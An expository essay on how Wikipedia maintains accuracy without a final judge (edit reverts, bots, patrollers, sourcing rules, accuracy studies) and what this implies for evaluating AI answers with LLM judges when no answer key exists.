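# Wikipedia-style peer review as a model for evaluating AI

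## What it means to check quality without a final judge

Evaluators usually test an AI system on questions whose answers they already know, and count how many it gets right. This works less and less well for large language models (LLMs), the AI systems that produce text. People now ask LLMs to summarise whole research literatures or attempt problems that no human has solved, and often nobody has an answer to compare theirs with. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of the day on 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A screening procedure built from LLMs let through answers to 144 of the questions. Human reviewers managed to check 91 of those and found correct answers to 10.

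Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001, appears to maintain quality without a final judge. Its English edition has more than seven million articles. Editors can change most of them without approval, and there is no list of true facts to check the changes against. Scientific American's *Wikipedia at 25* reported in January 2026 that researchers have often found its accuracy comparable to that of traditional encyclopedias. Perhaps a crowd of fallible AI models can do what these fallible editors do, but that depends on how the editors do it.

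### The life of an edit

The ecologist Ian Ramjohn made his first Wikipedia edit in 2004, when the site's page on the government of Trinidad and Tobago was about ten years out of date. Scientific American reports that he corrected the page in minutes, without an intermediary.

Most Wikipedia edits still appear to every reader as soon as they are saved, though some pages are protected, which means that only certain users may edit them. Suppose an editor changes the opening year in an article on a bridge from 1931 to 1934 and cites a local newspaper. Readers now see 1934, and the old text stays in the page history, a public list of every version of the article.

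The change also shows up on watchlists. Bruckman (2021) explains in *Should You Believe Wikipedia?* that a watchlist is an editor's personal list of articles to monitor, and that an article joins the list once the editor has worked on it. So the people most likely to notice the new date are the article's previous editors, though nobody assigns them to look.

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, an edit "has presumed consensus until it is disputed or reverted". If nobody objects, 1934 stands, whether ten people checked the newspaper or no one opened the page.

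But suppose one of the watchers remembers 1931 from a railway history. He can revert the edit, restoring the previous text. Under the policy, he should explain why, and she should look for a compromise wording instead of putting her version back. Two editors who keep reverting each other are in an "edit war", and an administrator may block them for it. Wikipedia's *Tip of the day/September 27* describes the customary but optional sequence as "bold, revert, discuss", meaning that an editor makes a change and discusses it if someone undoes it.

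Editors discuss an article on its talk page, a public page attached to every article. They are supposed to argue from sources and from Wikipedia's policies. The policy gives more weight to the quality of an argument than to the number of people who hold it, and "I just don't like it" usually counts for nothing. In the case of the bridge, editors may find that trains crossed in 1931 and cars in 1934, and include both dates in the article.

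If the two editors remain stuck, they can bring in outsiders. A third editor may give a non-binding opinion, a moderator on a noticeboard may help them compromise, or they may open a "request for comment", which advertises the question to the wider community. If they still can't agree, the article normally goes back to how it read before the disputed edit, although editors often remove a contentious claim about a living person. This default settles the deadlock without a judge's verdict. The settlement is provisional, since anyone with a new source or argument may reopen the matter later.

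### Authority over editors, but not over the text

Wikipedia has authorities, but their power is over editors' conduct, not the content of articles. The English edition has roughly 800 administrators, experienced editors whom other editors appoint and who can delete pages, protect them and block users. Above them, the Arbitration Committee, an elected panel of about fifteen editors, handles disputes that nobody else could resolve. In January 2025, for example, the committee barred eight editors from articles on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict because of how they had behaved. Under the consensus policy, administrators do not decide content issues authoritatively, and the committee does not settle content disputes.

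The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, also mostly stays out of editing. Maggie Dennis, one of its vice presidents, says in PEN America's *The Wikimedia Foundation's Crucial Spot on the Frontlines of the Disinformation War* that a community of more than 265,000 volunteers makes all editorial decisions under policies the volunteers wrote themselves. But the foundation keeps legal control, and editors may not undo its official interventions without permission.

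Wikipedia's co-founder Larry Sanger, now one of its sharper critics, agrees that the foundation's staff rarely control content. He objects to the senior editors, whom he considers powerful, mostly anonymous and accountable to nobody. He has a point, at least about their power, because a body that decides who may edit an article will influence how the article reads, even if it never rules on a sentence. Wikipedia therefore has a good deal of authority over the people who produce its content, though no central authority over the content itself. A system of AI reviewers could also have an enforcer that checks whether reviewers are following the rules, without needing to know the right answers.

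### How this differs from a journal's peer review

People often call all this peer review, as science librarian Diana Park does in the Scientific American article, but peer review at an academic journal works quite differently. A journal editor picks the reviewers, typically three experts, who read successive versions of a paper until they approve it. The journal then publishes the paper, which stays unchanged unless the journal retracts it. On Wikipedia, publication comes first, reviewers volunteer, and review has no end date.

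Bruckman, a computer scientist, uses the article on John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, to show how large the difference in scale can be. The article began in May 2005 as 182 words about an appeals court judge and had received nine edits before 19 July, the day Roberts was nominated to the Supreme Court. It received 31 edits that day, and the total had passed 1,200 by the end of the month. In July alone, 359 people edited it.

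Bruckman thinks that hundreds of volunteers do better than three experts "when every edit has strong evidence behind it". The condition matters because volunteers who know nothing about a subject can fix the grammar and not much else. She also notes that expert referees rarely have time to read the works a paper cites, and often have to assume that its authors describe them correctly.

Wikipedia also has an optional feature named "Peer review", where editors can ask for advice on an article. According to its page, most of the volunteers who respond lack expertise in the subject. From here on, "Wikipedia-style peer review" means the continuous process of editing, reverting and arguing that every article is open to, not this advice service.

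### Scoring an answer with and without a key

The ground truth is the correct answer to a question, known independently of the people or models being judged. An oracle is a source that always supplies it. Some large collaborations have something close to an oracle, and Fallis (2008), in *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, gives two examples. Code for the Linux operating system has to run, and when a volunteer in the public search for large prime numbers reports one, others can test whether it is prime. A false sentence in a Wikipedia article doesn't cause a crash as faulty code can, and Fallis observes that Wikipedia does not "bump up against reality" in the way these projects do.

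A program can check an AI model's mathematical result by rule or run its code against tests, but, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, this is not possible for answers in ordinary prose. This matters for benchmarks, the fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Reading thousands of prose answers by hand is slow, so researchers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares other models' outputs.

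A judge with an answer key needs to exercise little judgment. *Think, Verbalize, then Speak* (2025) instructs its judge to compare the submitted answer with the ground truth, whose validity "must not be questioned". Without a key, the judge has to work out for itself whether the answer is right.

Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, measured how much an answer key changes the judging. They computed the answers to 755 questions about perovskite solar cells, a newer kind of solar cell, from a database of 45,441 experimental devices. Six AI systems answered every question. A typical task is to find the median efficiency of a group of devices, and an answer counts as right if it falls within 5 per cent of the computed figure. If the true median is 18.0 per cent, a judge with the key can see that 18.5 is right and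 20.0 is wrong. Without the key, the judge sees only a fluent sentence containing 20.0, a believable figure for a solar cell. The system may, for instance, have calculated a mean instead of a median, an error that occurred in the study.

The table gives the results for the strongest judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on all 4,530 answers.

| What the judge received | Verdicts that matched the ground truth | Wrong answers it accepted | Correct answers it rejected |
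|---|---|---|---|
| Question, answer and key | 99.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Question, answer and the material the system had retrieved | 86.1% | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| Question and answer only | 84.9% | 11.1% | 30.7% |

The judge's 84.9 per cent agreement with the ground truth is only 5.3 points higher than a judge would have scored by rejecting every answer, because just 20.4 per cent of the answers were correct. The overall score can also mislead. With the retrieved material, the judge put the systems' average accuracy at 20.8 per cent, almost exactly the true value, but only because it rejected about as many correct answers as it accepted wrong ones. Two smaller open models were far worse judges. Without an answer key, both ranked first the system that had looked nothing up, whose true accuracy was 4.2 per cent.

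Solar cell records in a database are about as firm as ground truth gets outside mathematics. Elsewhere somebody has to create the ground truth, and *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) openly reports how this was done for its own study. The first automatic evaluator searched answers for matching text and was right 68.8 per cent of the time; among other errors, it misread the phrase "not a real syndrome". The researchers replaced it with a mixture of programmed checks and LLM classification, then compared 80 of the new evaluator's verdicts with those of one of the paper's authors, who agreed on 75. An answer key is therefore often the settled judgement of an earlier reviewer, so benchmarks are closer to Wikipedia than they first appear.

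### The argument and its conditions

Bruckman's case for trusting a busy Wikipedia article is that the more people have reviewed something, the more we can trust it. This reasoning needs three premises.

1. Reviewers see errors. People look at the text, and those who look can tell when something is wrong.
2. Corrections outlast errors. When someone fixes a mistake, the fix is more likely to stay than the mistake was.
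3. Reviewers err in different ways. What one person misses, another tends to catch.

If all three hold, text that has survived many reviewers is probably good, even though nobody compared it with the truth.

If each reader independently has a one-in-five chance of noticing a given error and fixing it for good, the chance that the error remains after *n* readers is 0.8ⁿ, which is 51 per cent for three readers and 11 per cent for ten. Three expert referees who each catch half of all errors would leave 12.5 per cent. On these invented figures, ten amateurs slightly outperform three experts. The result depends on readers having a reasonable chance of noticing errors, making fixes that last, and working independently. AI reviewers would have to meet the same three conditions.

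Someone has to notice an error before it can be corrected. In October 2008, Bruckman added a sentence to Wikipedia's article on the Massachusetts State House saying that her grandmother Norma had posed for a figure in one of its murals. No source supports this, but the sentence was still there in May 2020 because, she writes, no one cares about the Massachusetts State House. The claim is true, but a false one might well have lasted as long. Fallis argues that errors on little-read pages mislead few people. This defends the encyclopedia as a whole, but it doesn't justify inferring that a particular sentence is right because it has survived, which is the inference an evaluator of AI answers needs to make.

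A program can send every answer to AI reviewers, but they can still accept wrong ones. Without the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 46.6 per cent of the wrong answers from the one system in Han and colleagues' study that could query the database, compared with 6 to 11 per cent of those from systems that searched text. Nie and colleagues' screening procedure also let through answers that cited nonexistent references.

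Corrections may not last, because people who are wrong can edit too. Fallis points out that contributors may delete accurate information by mistake, and that experts may not bother to defend their work against someone with "an axe to grind". Wikipedia's main safeguard is verifiability, the rule that readers must be able to check a claim against a published, reliable source, which gives the person with better evidence a way to win. An LLM that revises its answer under criticism may likewise give up a right answer as readily as a wrong one. Ordinary AI-written text also has no public edit history, as Scientific American notes, and a reader cannot fix an AI summary the way Ramjohn fixed the page on Trinidad.

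Reviewers need to err in different ways, and this is probably the hardest condition for AI models to meet. Wikipedia's editors come from many countries and have read different books, whereas language models learn from overlapping text, and a few companies build most of the leading ones. Nie and colleagues found that OpenAI's models, when judging with simple prompts, overrated answers from other OpenAI models. If reviewers make mistakes on the same items (correlated errors), further approvals add little evidence beyond the first.

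## How Wikipedia's errors are found and removed

Wikipedia has several layers of checking for new errors. Programs run the first layers and act within seconds on damage they can recognise from the edit itself. People do the rest more slowly, and can catch mistakes that take some knowledge to see. There is no answer key to check edits against, so whether an error survives depends largely on how plausible it looks.

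### From edit filters to readers

Wikipedia's edit filter checks a change against programmed rules when someone tries to save it. The rules describe patterns of text, such as common obscenities, and the filter can block an edit that matches. This works against crude and repetitive vandalism, Wikipedia's term for deliberate damage. It won't stop someone from changing a bridge's opening year from 1934 to 1931, because the new text looks as ordinary as the old.

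ClueBot NG, a bot (a program that edits Wikipedia automatically), removes vandalism that has already reached the page. An earlier version, ClueBot, started in 2007 and scored edits using hand-written rules about things such as profanity, grammar and personal attacks. *This machine kills trolls*, an article about the bots, reports that ClueBot corrected more than 21,000 cases of vandalism in its first two months, though its rules caught only the most obvious ones. In 2010 Christopher Breneman and Naomi Amethyst created ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to estimate the probability that an edit is vandalism. If the probability is high enough, the bot reverts the edit and warns the user without human involvement.

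The next layer is patrollers, volunteers who watch a running list of recent changes to the whole encyclopedia. They often know little about the subject of an edit, so they look for warning signs, such as a startling claim with no source. When they find a bad edit, they may check the same user's other edits.

Having a person check every Wikipedia edit once would take 28,000 volunteers five minutes a day, based on figures from Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*. They counted about 280,000 edits a day and assumed that a person needs 30 seconds to judge one. They recommended that Wikipedia organise something like this, but patrolling is still voluntary.

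People with an article on their watchlist see far fewer edits than patrollers do, and they usually know the article and often its subject. They are the most likely to spot a wrong but plausible date or a subtly misdescribed theory. Articles that no active editor watches don't get this check.

Ordinary readers are the last check for errors. In May 2005 someone wrote in the biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that he had been involved in the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The claim stayed up until September, when a friend of Seigenthaler's found it. Copies on other websites stayed up for another three weeks.

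Most Wikipedia readers never edit. In January 2006 someone deleted all the text of the article "Message", which in 2007 was Google's top result for the word. The page stayed blank for 35 hours, and Priedhorsky and colleagues estimate that it received 120,000 views in that time. They suggest that there may have been no Wikipedia editors among those viewers. Across the encyclopedia, they found essentially no correlation between how often people read an article and how often they edit it. A large readership therefore doesn't by itself supply the many reviewers that Bruckman's argument depends on.

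### How quickly editors undo damage

Priedhorsky and colleagues also estimated how often a reader encounters a damaged page. Their data covered almost 58 million versions of English Wikipedia articles, from September 2002 to October 2006, and they used server logs and traffic data to estimate how many people had viewed each version. They counted a version as damaged if a later editor restored an earlier text and either described this as repairing vandalism or used an anti-vandalism tool.

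"Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia" (2007) identified 2.1 million incidents of damage. Editors repaired 42 per cent of them within one estimated view, so almost nobody saw the damage. Of 51 billion page views in the period studied, 188 million showed a damaged article, or about 1 in 270. The rate had risen to about 1 in 150 by October 2006, although the growth seemed to stop when anti-vandalism bots came into wide use that year.

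About 11 per cent of damage incidents lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 lasted for more than 10,000.

These figures cover only the damage that somebody noticed, so a false sentence that nobody has reverted counts as sound text, however many people have read it. The method also misses some of the damage that editors did repair. Three judges examined 676 reverted versions, and the automatic rule identified only 62 per cent of those they considered damaged. About a quarter of the versions it picked out weren't damaged. The 1 in 270 figure is probably best read as a rough estimate for conspicuous damage.

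The judges then sorted 308 damage incidents by type, and could assign more than one type to each. They classed 53 per cent as nonsense, 28 per cent as offensive and 20 per cent as misinformation, such as a changed date or an inserted "not". They agreed much less on misinformation than on most other types. At least one judge saw it in 126 incidents, but all three saw it in only 28 of those. The judges saw only edits that someone had already reverted, and they often spent a minute or two on research. Patrollers have a harder job because they must pick out such edits from among thousands of good ones.

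The bot ClueBot NG broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) compares Wikipedia with and without the bot during this period. Bad edits took almost twice as long to revert when it was offline. Editors reverted a smaller share of edits then, but they reverted the remaining bad ones later.

People can do the bot's work if they have to, though more slowly. But if the editors watching an article on medieval taxation lose interest, no program can take over from them.

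### False claims that look true

A researcher who plants errors knows which statements are false and can count the ones that editors miss. In November and December 2007, the philosopher P.D. Magnus added invented details to Wikipedia's articles on philosophers to measure how often editors quickly correct small inaccuracies (Magnus 2008, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia*). *48 Hours on Wikipedia* (Anderson 2008) reports that editors corrected between a third and a half of them within 48 hours, with a median response time of two and a quarter hours.

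The median leaves out the false claims that nobody responded to. *Fibs in the Wikipedia* lists all 36 fibs that Magnus inserted. Editors reverted 15, marked three as needing a citation and left 18 alone. Fourteen of the 15 reverts came within eight hours. Over roughly the next 40 hours, editors removed only one of the remaining 22 fibs and marked two more. Errors that survived the first few hours apparently tended to stay, at least for the two days that Magnus measured.

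Editors took two minutes to remove the false claim that a wild dog had mauled the young Kierkegaard. They left in place the false claims that Kant's friends had admired his poetry, that the philosopher Salomon Maimon had died after a duel, and that Karl Popper had recommended milking cows as a preparation for philosophy. A subject's fame didn't reliably protect against errors, since the false claims about Descartes, Hume and Bertrand Russell all survived.

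The reverts were also not all independent. One editor removed three fibs in a row, about Carl Hempel, Montaigne and Aquinas, each about 45 minutes after Magnus had added it. This editor's user page described a routine of mostly "vandal patrol and minor edits". Another editor removed three more in the same way. If Magnus had planted only the fib that Aquinas encouraged eating beans, it might well have lasted.

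Editors also didn't need to know that a claim was false to remove it. One editor deleted an invented nickname for Heidegger, objecting to "undue weight to trivial assertion". Another deleted Foucault's imaginary paintings and sent a standard warning about adding material without a reliable source. Both objections would apply equally to a true statement, and someone could have removed Bruckman's grandmother from the State House article on the same grounds. Rules about form help editors who don't know whether a claim is true, but they also lead editors to remove some accurate material.

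Route Fifty's *Wikipedia comes clean quick* (2006) reports an earlier experiment in which Alexander Halavais, a professor, inserted obscure falsehoods, including an Oscar for the Disney film *The Rescuers Down Under*. He expected them to last for some time, but volunteers removed them all within three hours. Volunteers may have caught more of his falsehoods than Magnus's partly because editors can look up everything a user has changed, so finding one falsehood exposes the rest. Magnus tried to disguise the connection between his, though Anderson notes that patrollers still fixed 20 to 25 per cent of them.

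*Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus 2023) repeated the original study and found "surprisingly similar results", although Wikipedia had started using ClueBot NG, a bot that detects vandalism, between the two studies. Both studies are small, but they suggest that better detection of vandalism has done little to remove plausible falsehoods.

Some hoaxers invent an entire article. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied how long such articles survive, using hoaxes that editors had exposed. *False Information on Web and Social Media* (2018), a survey of the field, reports their finding that editors identified 90 per cent within an hour of the article's approval, while about 1 per cent lasted for more than a year. Those that survived for at least a week received a median of 3 views a day, compared with 3.5 for similar genuine articles. About 1 per cent of hoaxes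 had at least 100 views a day.

Hoaxes that went undetected for at least a month had a median length of 134 words, almost twice that of legitimate articles, according to *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023). In that paper's own, smaller sample, most hoaxes were about as long as genuine articles from the same period or slightly shorter, but they had fewer links to pages outside Wikipedia. A hoaxer can easily make an article longer, but presumably has more trouble finding outside evidence for something that doesn't exist. Neither sample includes hoaxes that nobody has discovered, so the true share lasting more than a year may be higher than 1 per cent.

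### Why fast repair leaves many errors in place

Two numbers determine how many errors Wikipedia contains at any moment: how many arrive each day and how long they last. Once the total has settled down,

errors present = errors arriving per day × average lifetime in days.

Suppose Wikipedia gains 100 errors every day. Editors remove 95 of them after one hour, and the other five last 200 days. At any given time, Wikipedia then contains about 4 of the short-lived errors (95 × 1/24) and 1,000 of the long-lived ones (5 × 200). A study of repair times could truthfully report that the median error lasts one hour and that editors fix 95 per cent of errors within that time, even though almost all the errors a reader could find at a given moment are long-lived.

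These numbers are invented, but they help to show which improvements matter.

| Change to the example | Short-lived errors present | Long-lived errors present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 1,000 |
| Quick repairs take two hours, as if a bot had failed | 8 | 1,000 |
| Quick repairs take half an hour | 2 | 1,000 |
| Editors catch one of the five slow errors within an hour | 4 | 800 |
| The slow errors last 100 days | 4 | 500 |

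Doubling the speed of quick repairs leaves two fewer errors in the encyclopedia, while catching one more of each day's five slow errors leaves 200 fewer. If editors never found any of those five, 1,825 errors would build up in the first year, and the number would keep growing.

The table counts all errors equally, so it understates the value of the bots. An obscenity on a head of state's page can reach thousands of readers in an hour, while a wrong date in an obscure biography may reach none in a month. Fast repair greatly reduces the errors readers see on an average visit to Wikipedia, but it does much less to improve the accuracy of the text as a whole. That overall accuracy is what matters to someone who wants to know whether a particular surviving sentence is true.

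Some errors on Wikipedia last for years. *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia* (Bayer, 2025) describes a study by Shi and colleagues of 1,181 Wikipedia citations of retracted papers (those a journal has withdrawn). They judged 71.6 per cent of the citations problematic, because editors had added them before the retraction, or afterwards without mentioning it. The problematic citations lasted for a median of 1,344 days, more than three and a half years. The median time to correction was 228 days in the physical sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences, according to Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds*.

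A Wikipedia bot finds citations of retracted papers and puts a prominent notice in the reference list, but someone who understands how much of the claim still holds has to rewrite the sentence that relied on the paper. Shi and colleagues found that corrections came faster where there were signs of human attention, and more slowly when other researchers had cited the retracted paper often.

A 2014 article in the New England Journal of Medicine examined Wikipedia's pages on 22 prescription drugs for which the US Food and Drug Administration had issued new safety warnings. Editors had updated 41 per cent of the pages within two weeks and another 23 per cent later. The remaining 36 per cent still lacked the warning after more than a year.

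Most of Wikipedia's defences respond to edits, but an article can also become wrong without being edited, such as when a journal retracts a paper or a regulator issues a warning. The edit filter and ClueBot NG then have no edit to block or revert, and no change appears on anyone's watchlist. The error has to be found by someone who already knows the news or is looking for outdated text.

Studies of repair times can miss the period before anyone notices an error. *Timely quality problem resolution in peer production systems* (2025) examines 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia and defines cleanup time as the time from when an editor detects a problem to when it is resolved. This is a sensible way to study how editors work, but a mistake that went unnoticed for five years and was fixed an hour after detection would count as one hour.

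### How accurate the articles are

The best-known attempt to count Wikipedia's remaining errors by checking its articles is Jim Giles's December 2005 report in *Nature*. *Nature* sent experts pairs of articles on 42 scientific topics, one from Wikipedia and one from Encyclopædia Britannica, and tried to conceal which was which. The experts found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025) gives the averages as 3.85 per article for Wikipedia and 2.92 for Britannica. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors, such as a misinterpretation of an important concept.

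Nature concluded that Wikipedia's science articles were nearly as accurate as Britannica's. In 2006 Britannica called the study "fatally flawed". It complained that Nature had given some reviewers excerpts instead of full articles, and had combined material from different articles, including some from an edition for young readers. Nature had not checked whether the alleged errors were errors, and Britannica regarded many of them as differences of editorial opinion. Britannica also pointed out that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies even by Nature's count, and said that its own faults were more often omissions than false statements.

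Nature stood by its result. It acknowledged the compiled extracts but replied that it had used excerpts from both encyclopedias and that reviewers' mistakes would not have favoured either side. This is a reasonable defence of the comparison, since reviewers who don't know which encyclopedia an article comes from can't easily favour one. The error totals are harder to defend this way, because a reviewer's mistaken objection still counts as an error. A sample of 42 science topics also can't establish much about the rest of Wikipedia, which already had more than a million articles. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), an essay on Wikipedia research, calls the test informal and adds that quality involves much more than the number of factual errors.

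Later studies found large differences between subjects. A 2008 paper in Reference Services Review compared nine historical articles with their counterparts in other reference works and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80 per cent, against 95 to 96 per cent for the others. In a 2012 study by Reavley and colleagues, experts rated Wikipedia's mental health articles above Britannica and a psychiatry textbook on everything except readability. A 2014 study in PLOS ONE compared Wikipedia's drug information with a pharmacology textbook and found it 99.7 per cent accurate but only 83.8 per cent complete.

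Other studies have also found Wikipedia incomplete. George Bragues found no outright errors in its articles on seven major Western philosophers, but on average they covered only 52 per cent of the themes that four reference works agreed were important. In 2011, Adam Brown examined thousands of articles on American politicians and elections and found them generally accurate but full of omissions. One would expect roughly this pattern from a system built around reverting bad edits, because editors have no edit to revert when material was never added.

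Most of these studies are more than ten years old, and Wikipedia may have improved. Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that it had become more reliable as its editors took a harder line on pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

All the accuracy studies so far needed a standard from outside Wikipedia, because the editing process doesn't count the errors that editors leave uncorrected. Nature and Reavley and colleagues recruited experts, the pharmacology researchers used a textbook, and Bragues used other reference works. The evidence that Wikipedia works without a final judge therefore comes largely from outside checks. Anyone who builds a similar system from AI models will need to check at least a sample of its answers against an outside standard before claiming that it works.

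In the most recent large study, *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) looked for facts in the English Wikipedia that contradict something elsewhere in it. They built CLAIRE, a system in which an LLM searches Wikipedia for passages that may conflict with a given statement and presents them to a person. CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and human checkers confirmed that 23 of these, or 3.3 per cent of the sample, were inconsistent. With the margin of error, this implies between 37.6 million and 121.9 million inconsistent facts in the whole encyclopedia.

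The 3.3 per cent is a minimum for contradictions, since CLAIRE can overlook them, but it isn't an error rate. When two articles disagree, the fact in the sample may be the correct one. If an error appears only once in Wikipedia, or if every article repeats it, there is no contradiction to find. Semnani and colleagues also report rates by subject, including 17.7 per cent for history, the highest, and 16.9 per cent for everyday life. These are hard to reconcile with 3.3 per cent overall, and 23 confirmed cases are too few to give reliable rates by subject.

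They also put together a separate collection of facts, chosen to include more inconsistencies. Of the 331 inconsistent facts they classified, 54.7 per cent involved numbers, and 23 per cent were numbers that were off by one. Such errors are hard to notice because they have no odd wording for a filter to match, and a patroller would have to look the number up.

Software can speed up the search. In a test with experienced Wikipedia editors, participants who used CLAIRE found 64.7 per cent more inconsistencies in the same amount of time. The fully automatic systems of 2025 were less impressive. Given an inconsistent fact and a consistent one, the best of them rated the inconsistent one as more suspicious about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

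After confirming a contradiction, an editor still has to correct it. Bayer repeats the study's example of François de Bourbon-Montpensier, a French nobleman who was born in 1492 and became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. A summary table in another Wikipedia article dated the creation of the title to 1492, the year he was born. Comparing the two pages shows that they can't both be right, but an editor has to consult a source outside Wikipedia to correct the date.

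## Why Wikipedia needs outside sources

An editor can correct the date of François de Bourbon-Montpensier's title without being a historian of the French nobility, as long as she has a reliable book that gives the date and other editors can look it up. Wikipedia's sourcing rules replace the question of whether a claim is true, which may take an expert to answer, with whether it appears in the cited source, which a careful reader can usually check.

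### The sourcing rules

Under Wikipedia's verifiability policy, everything in an article must come from a published, reliable source. Quotations, and anything editors have challenged or are likely to challenge, also need a citation. An editor who is certain of a fact still can't add it if nobody has published it. Whoever adds a statement has to supply the source, so an editor who doubts it doesn't have to prove it false.

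An editor could still combine accurate sources into a claim that appears in none of them. Wikipedia's no original research policy forbids this. It gives the example of a sentence saying that the United Nations exists to keep the peace, but that there have been 160 wars since its creation. Both halves may have good sources, but together they imply that the UN has failed. Writing "only 160 wars" would imply that it has succeeded. The policy does allow simple arithmetic, such as working out someone's age.

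A source counts as reliable if it has a reputation for checking facts. Academic journals, textbooks and respected newspapers usually qualify, while personal blogs usually don't. Reliability also depends on the claim, so a newspaper that is good enough for an election result isn't good enough for a medical claim. Editors may use primary sources, such as court records, only for plain facts that any educated person could confirm by reading the source.

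These rules let editors settle many disagreements by reading the sources. Editors still have to judge which sources are reliable, largely by reputation, and whether a well-sourced fact belongs in the article.

### Settling a dispute by opening the source

Suppose the article on the bridge says it was the first in the county to carry both trains and cars, and cites a 1934 newspaper report. Another editor doubts this, opens the report and finds that it calls the bridge "among the first". He still doesn't know whether the claim is true, but he can see that the report doesn't support it. He tags the sentence "failed verification" and copies the newspaper's wording to the talk page.

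The editor who wrote the sentence now has to find a better source. She consults histories of the county's railways and roads, and neither mentions an earlier bridge of this kind. This is decent evidence that she was right, but neither book calls the bridge the first, and drawing that conclusion herself would be original research. The two editors settle on "among the first". If she later finds an engineering journal that calls the bridge the first, she can restore her sentence, and the other editor would need a specific objection to remove it.

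Neither of them had to know anything about bridges. The cost is that readers may miss out on a true and more interesting fact.

### Borrowed checking

Wikipedia has no final judge of its own content, but many of its sources come from institutions that do. A journal's editor can reject a paper, a newspaper's editor can hold back a story, and a court hears evidence before it rules. These institutions make mistakes, so they aren't oracles, but they have examined things that Wikipedia's editors never see, such as laboratory data and witnesses. Wikipedia therefore works "without an oracle" only in the sense that it leaves much of the checking to others.

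Sanger has used this point to argue against the idea that Wikipedia makes experts unnecessary. In *The Fate of Expertise After Wikipedia*, the writer Stephen Downes summarises Sanger's argument that Wikipedia succeeds by tracking expert opinion, as its verifiability policy shows. If so, a group of amateurs with no expert literature to consult couldn't expect the same results.

### Missing, wrong and circular sources

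Many statements on Wikipedia have no source. In September 2025, more than 550,000 articles in the English edition had at least one "citation needed" tag, according to Sáez Trumper (2026), in *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia*. This is about 8 per cent of all articles, and it excludes those whose unsourced statements nobody has tagged.

Reliable sources can also be wrong. For years the verifiability policy stated that the threshold for inclusion was "verifiability, not truth". *Verifiable but not false*, an essay by Wikipedia editors, rejects the reading that Wikipedia doesn't care about truth and discusses how to keep out known falsehoods. The essay isn't binding, but the policy itself lets editors agree to omit a claim even if it has a source.

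A harder problem arises when the source got its information from Wikipedia. In 2009 someone added the wrong release year, 1991, to the article on the Casio F-91W watch, and a BBC article repeated it in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly told people who contacted them that the year was 1989, but 1991 was difficult to remove because Wikipedia editors usually consider the BBC reliable. Editors restored 1989 only after the American television station KSNV reported on the mistake in 2019, which gave them a published source to cite.

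The cartoonist Randall Munroe named this process "citogenesis" in 2011. In another case, an editor wrote in 2007 that people in parts of northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". Someone removed the claim in 2010, but it returned in 2015 with a source from 2011. In 2023, the linguist Ben Zimmer traced the word to the 2007 edit, but by then it had appeared in books. People now use the word, so the false claim has become partly true.

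Wikipedia's policy bans citing Wikipedia, its copies or publications that rely on it. This is hard to enforce when a journalist doesn't say where a fact came from. Editors can use the page history to see when a claim was added to the article and treat any later source with suspicion unless it shows independent research.

Fallis thought readers could fairly easily recognise a word-for-word copy of a Wikipedia article and realise that it provides little corroboration. Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, replied that Wikipedia articles change, so a page copied a year ago may no longer look like a copy. The Casio case supports Magnus, because a journalist who takes one date from Wikipedia and writes the rest leaves no matching text.

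### How often citations support the text

The sourcing rules only work if the cited sources support what editors write. Walden, Ricci and colleagues tested this on 1,485 biographies in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025). A language model, GPT-4o-mini, split the sentences into single claims and judged whether the cited web pages supported each one. It judged 26.5 per cent of the claims in the main text to be unsupported by those pages.

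This figure isn't an error rate. The study covered only sources that are free to read online, so support for some claims may be in a book or behind a paywall. Editors also often cite a source once for a whole paragraph, so a claim's source may be attached to a different sentence. On the other hand, the study examined only sentences with citations. Walden and colleagues suspect that the share of supported claims would be lower if they included every sentence that ought to have a citation.

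Claims in an article's introduction are even harder to trace to a source. Editors may leave citations out of the introduction if the main text covers the same facts, but the main text didn't support 19.3 per cent of introductory claims, including some dates and places of birth or death. For 82 per cent of introductory claims, a reader couldn't find a source through the main text because the relevant sentences had no citation.

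Deciding whether a source supports a claim also takes more judgment than the bridge example suggests. When three of the researchers tried it on 160 claims, with two judging each claim, their agreement was 0.54 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Sometimes the evidence is spread over several sentences, and readers may reasonably disagree about what those sentences imply together.

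AI systems that cite sources have similar problems. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reports a finding by Wu and colleagues that about 30 per cent of statements from GPT-4o, an older model, lacked support even when it could search the web. The Wikipedia study used different material and methods, so its similar figure doesn't show that GPT-4o was as careful as Wikipedia's editors.

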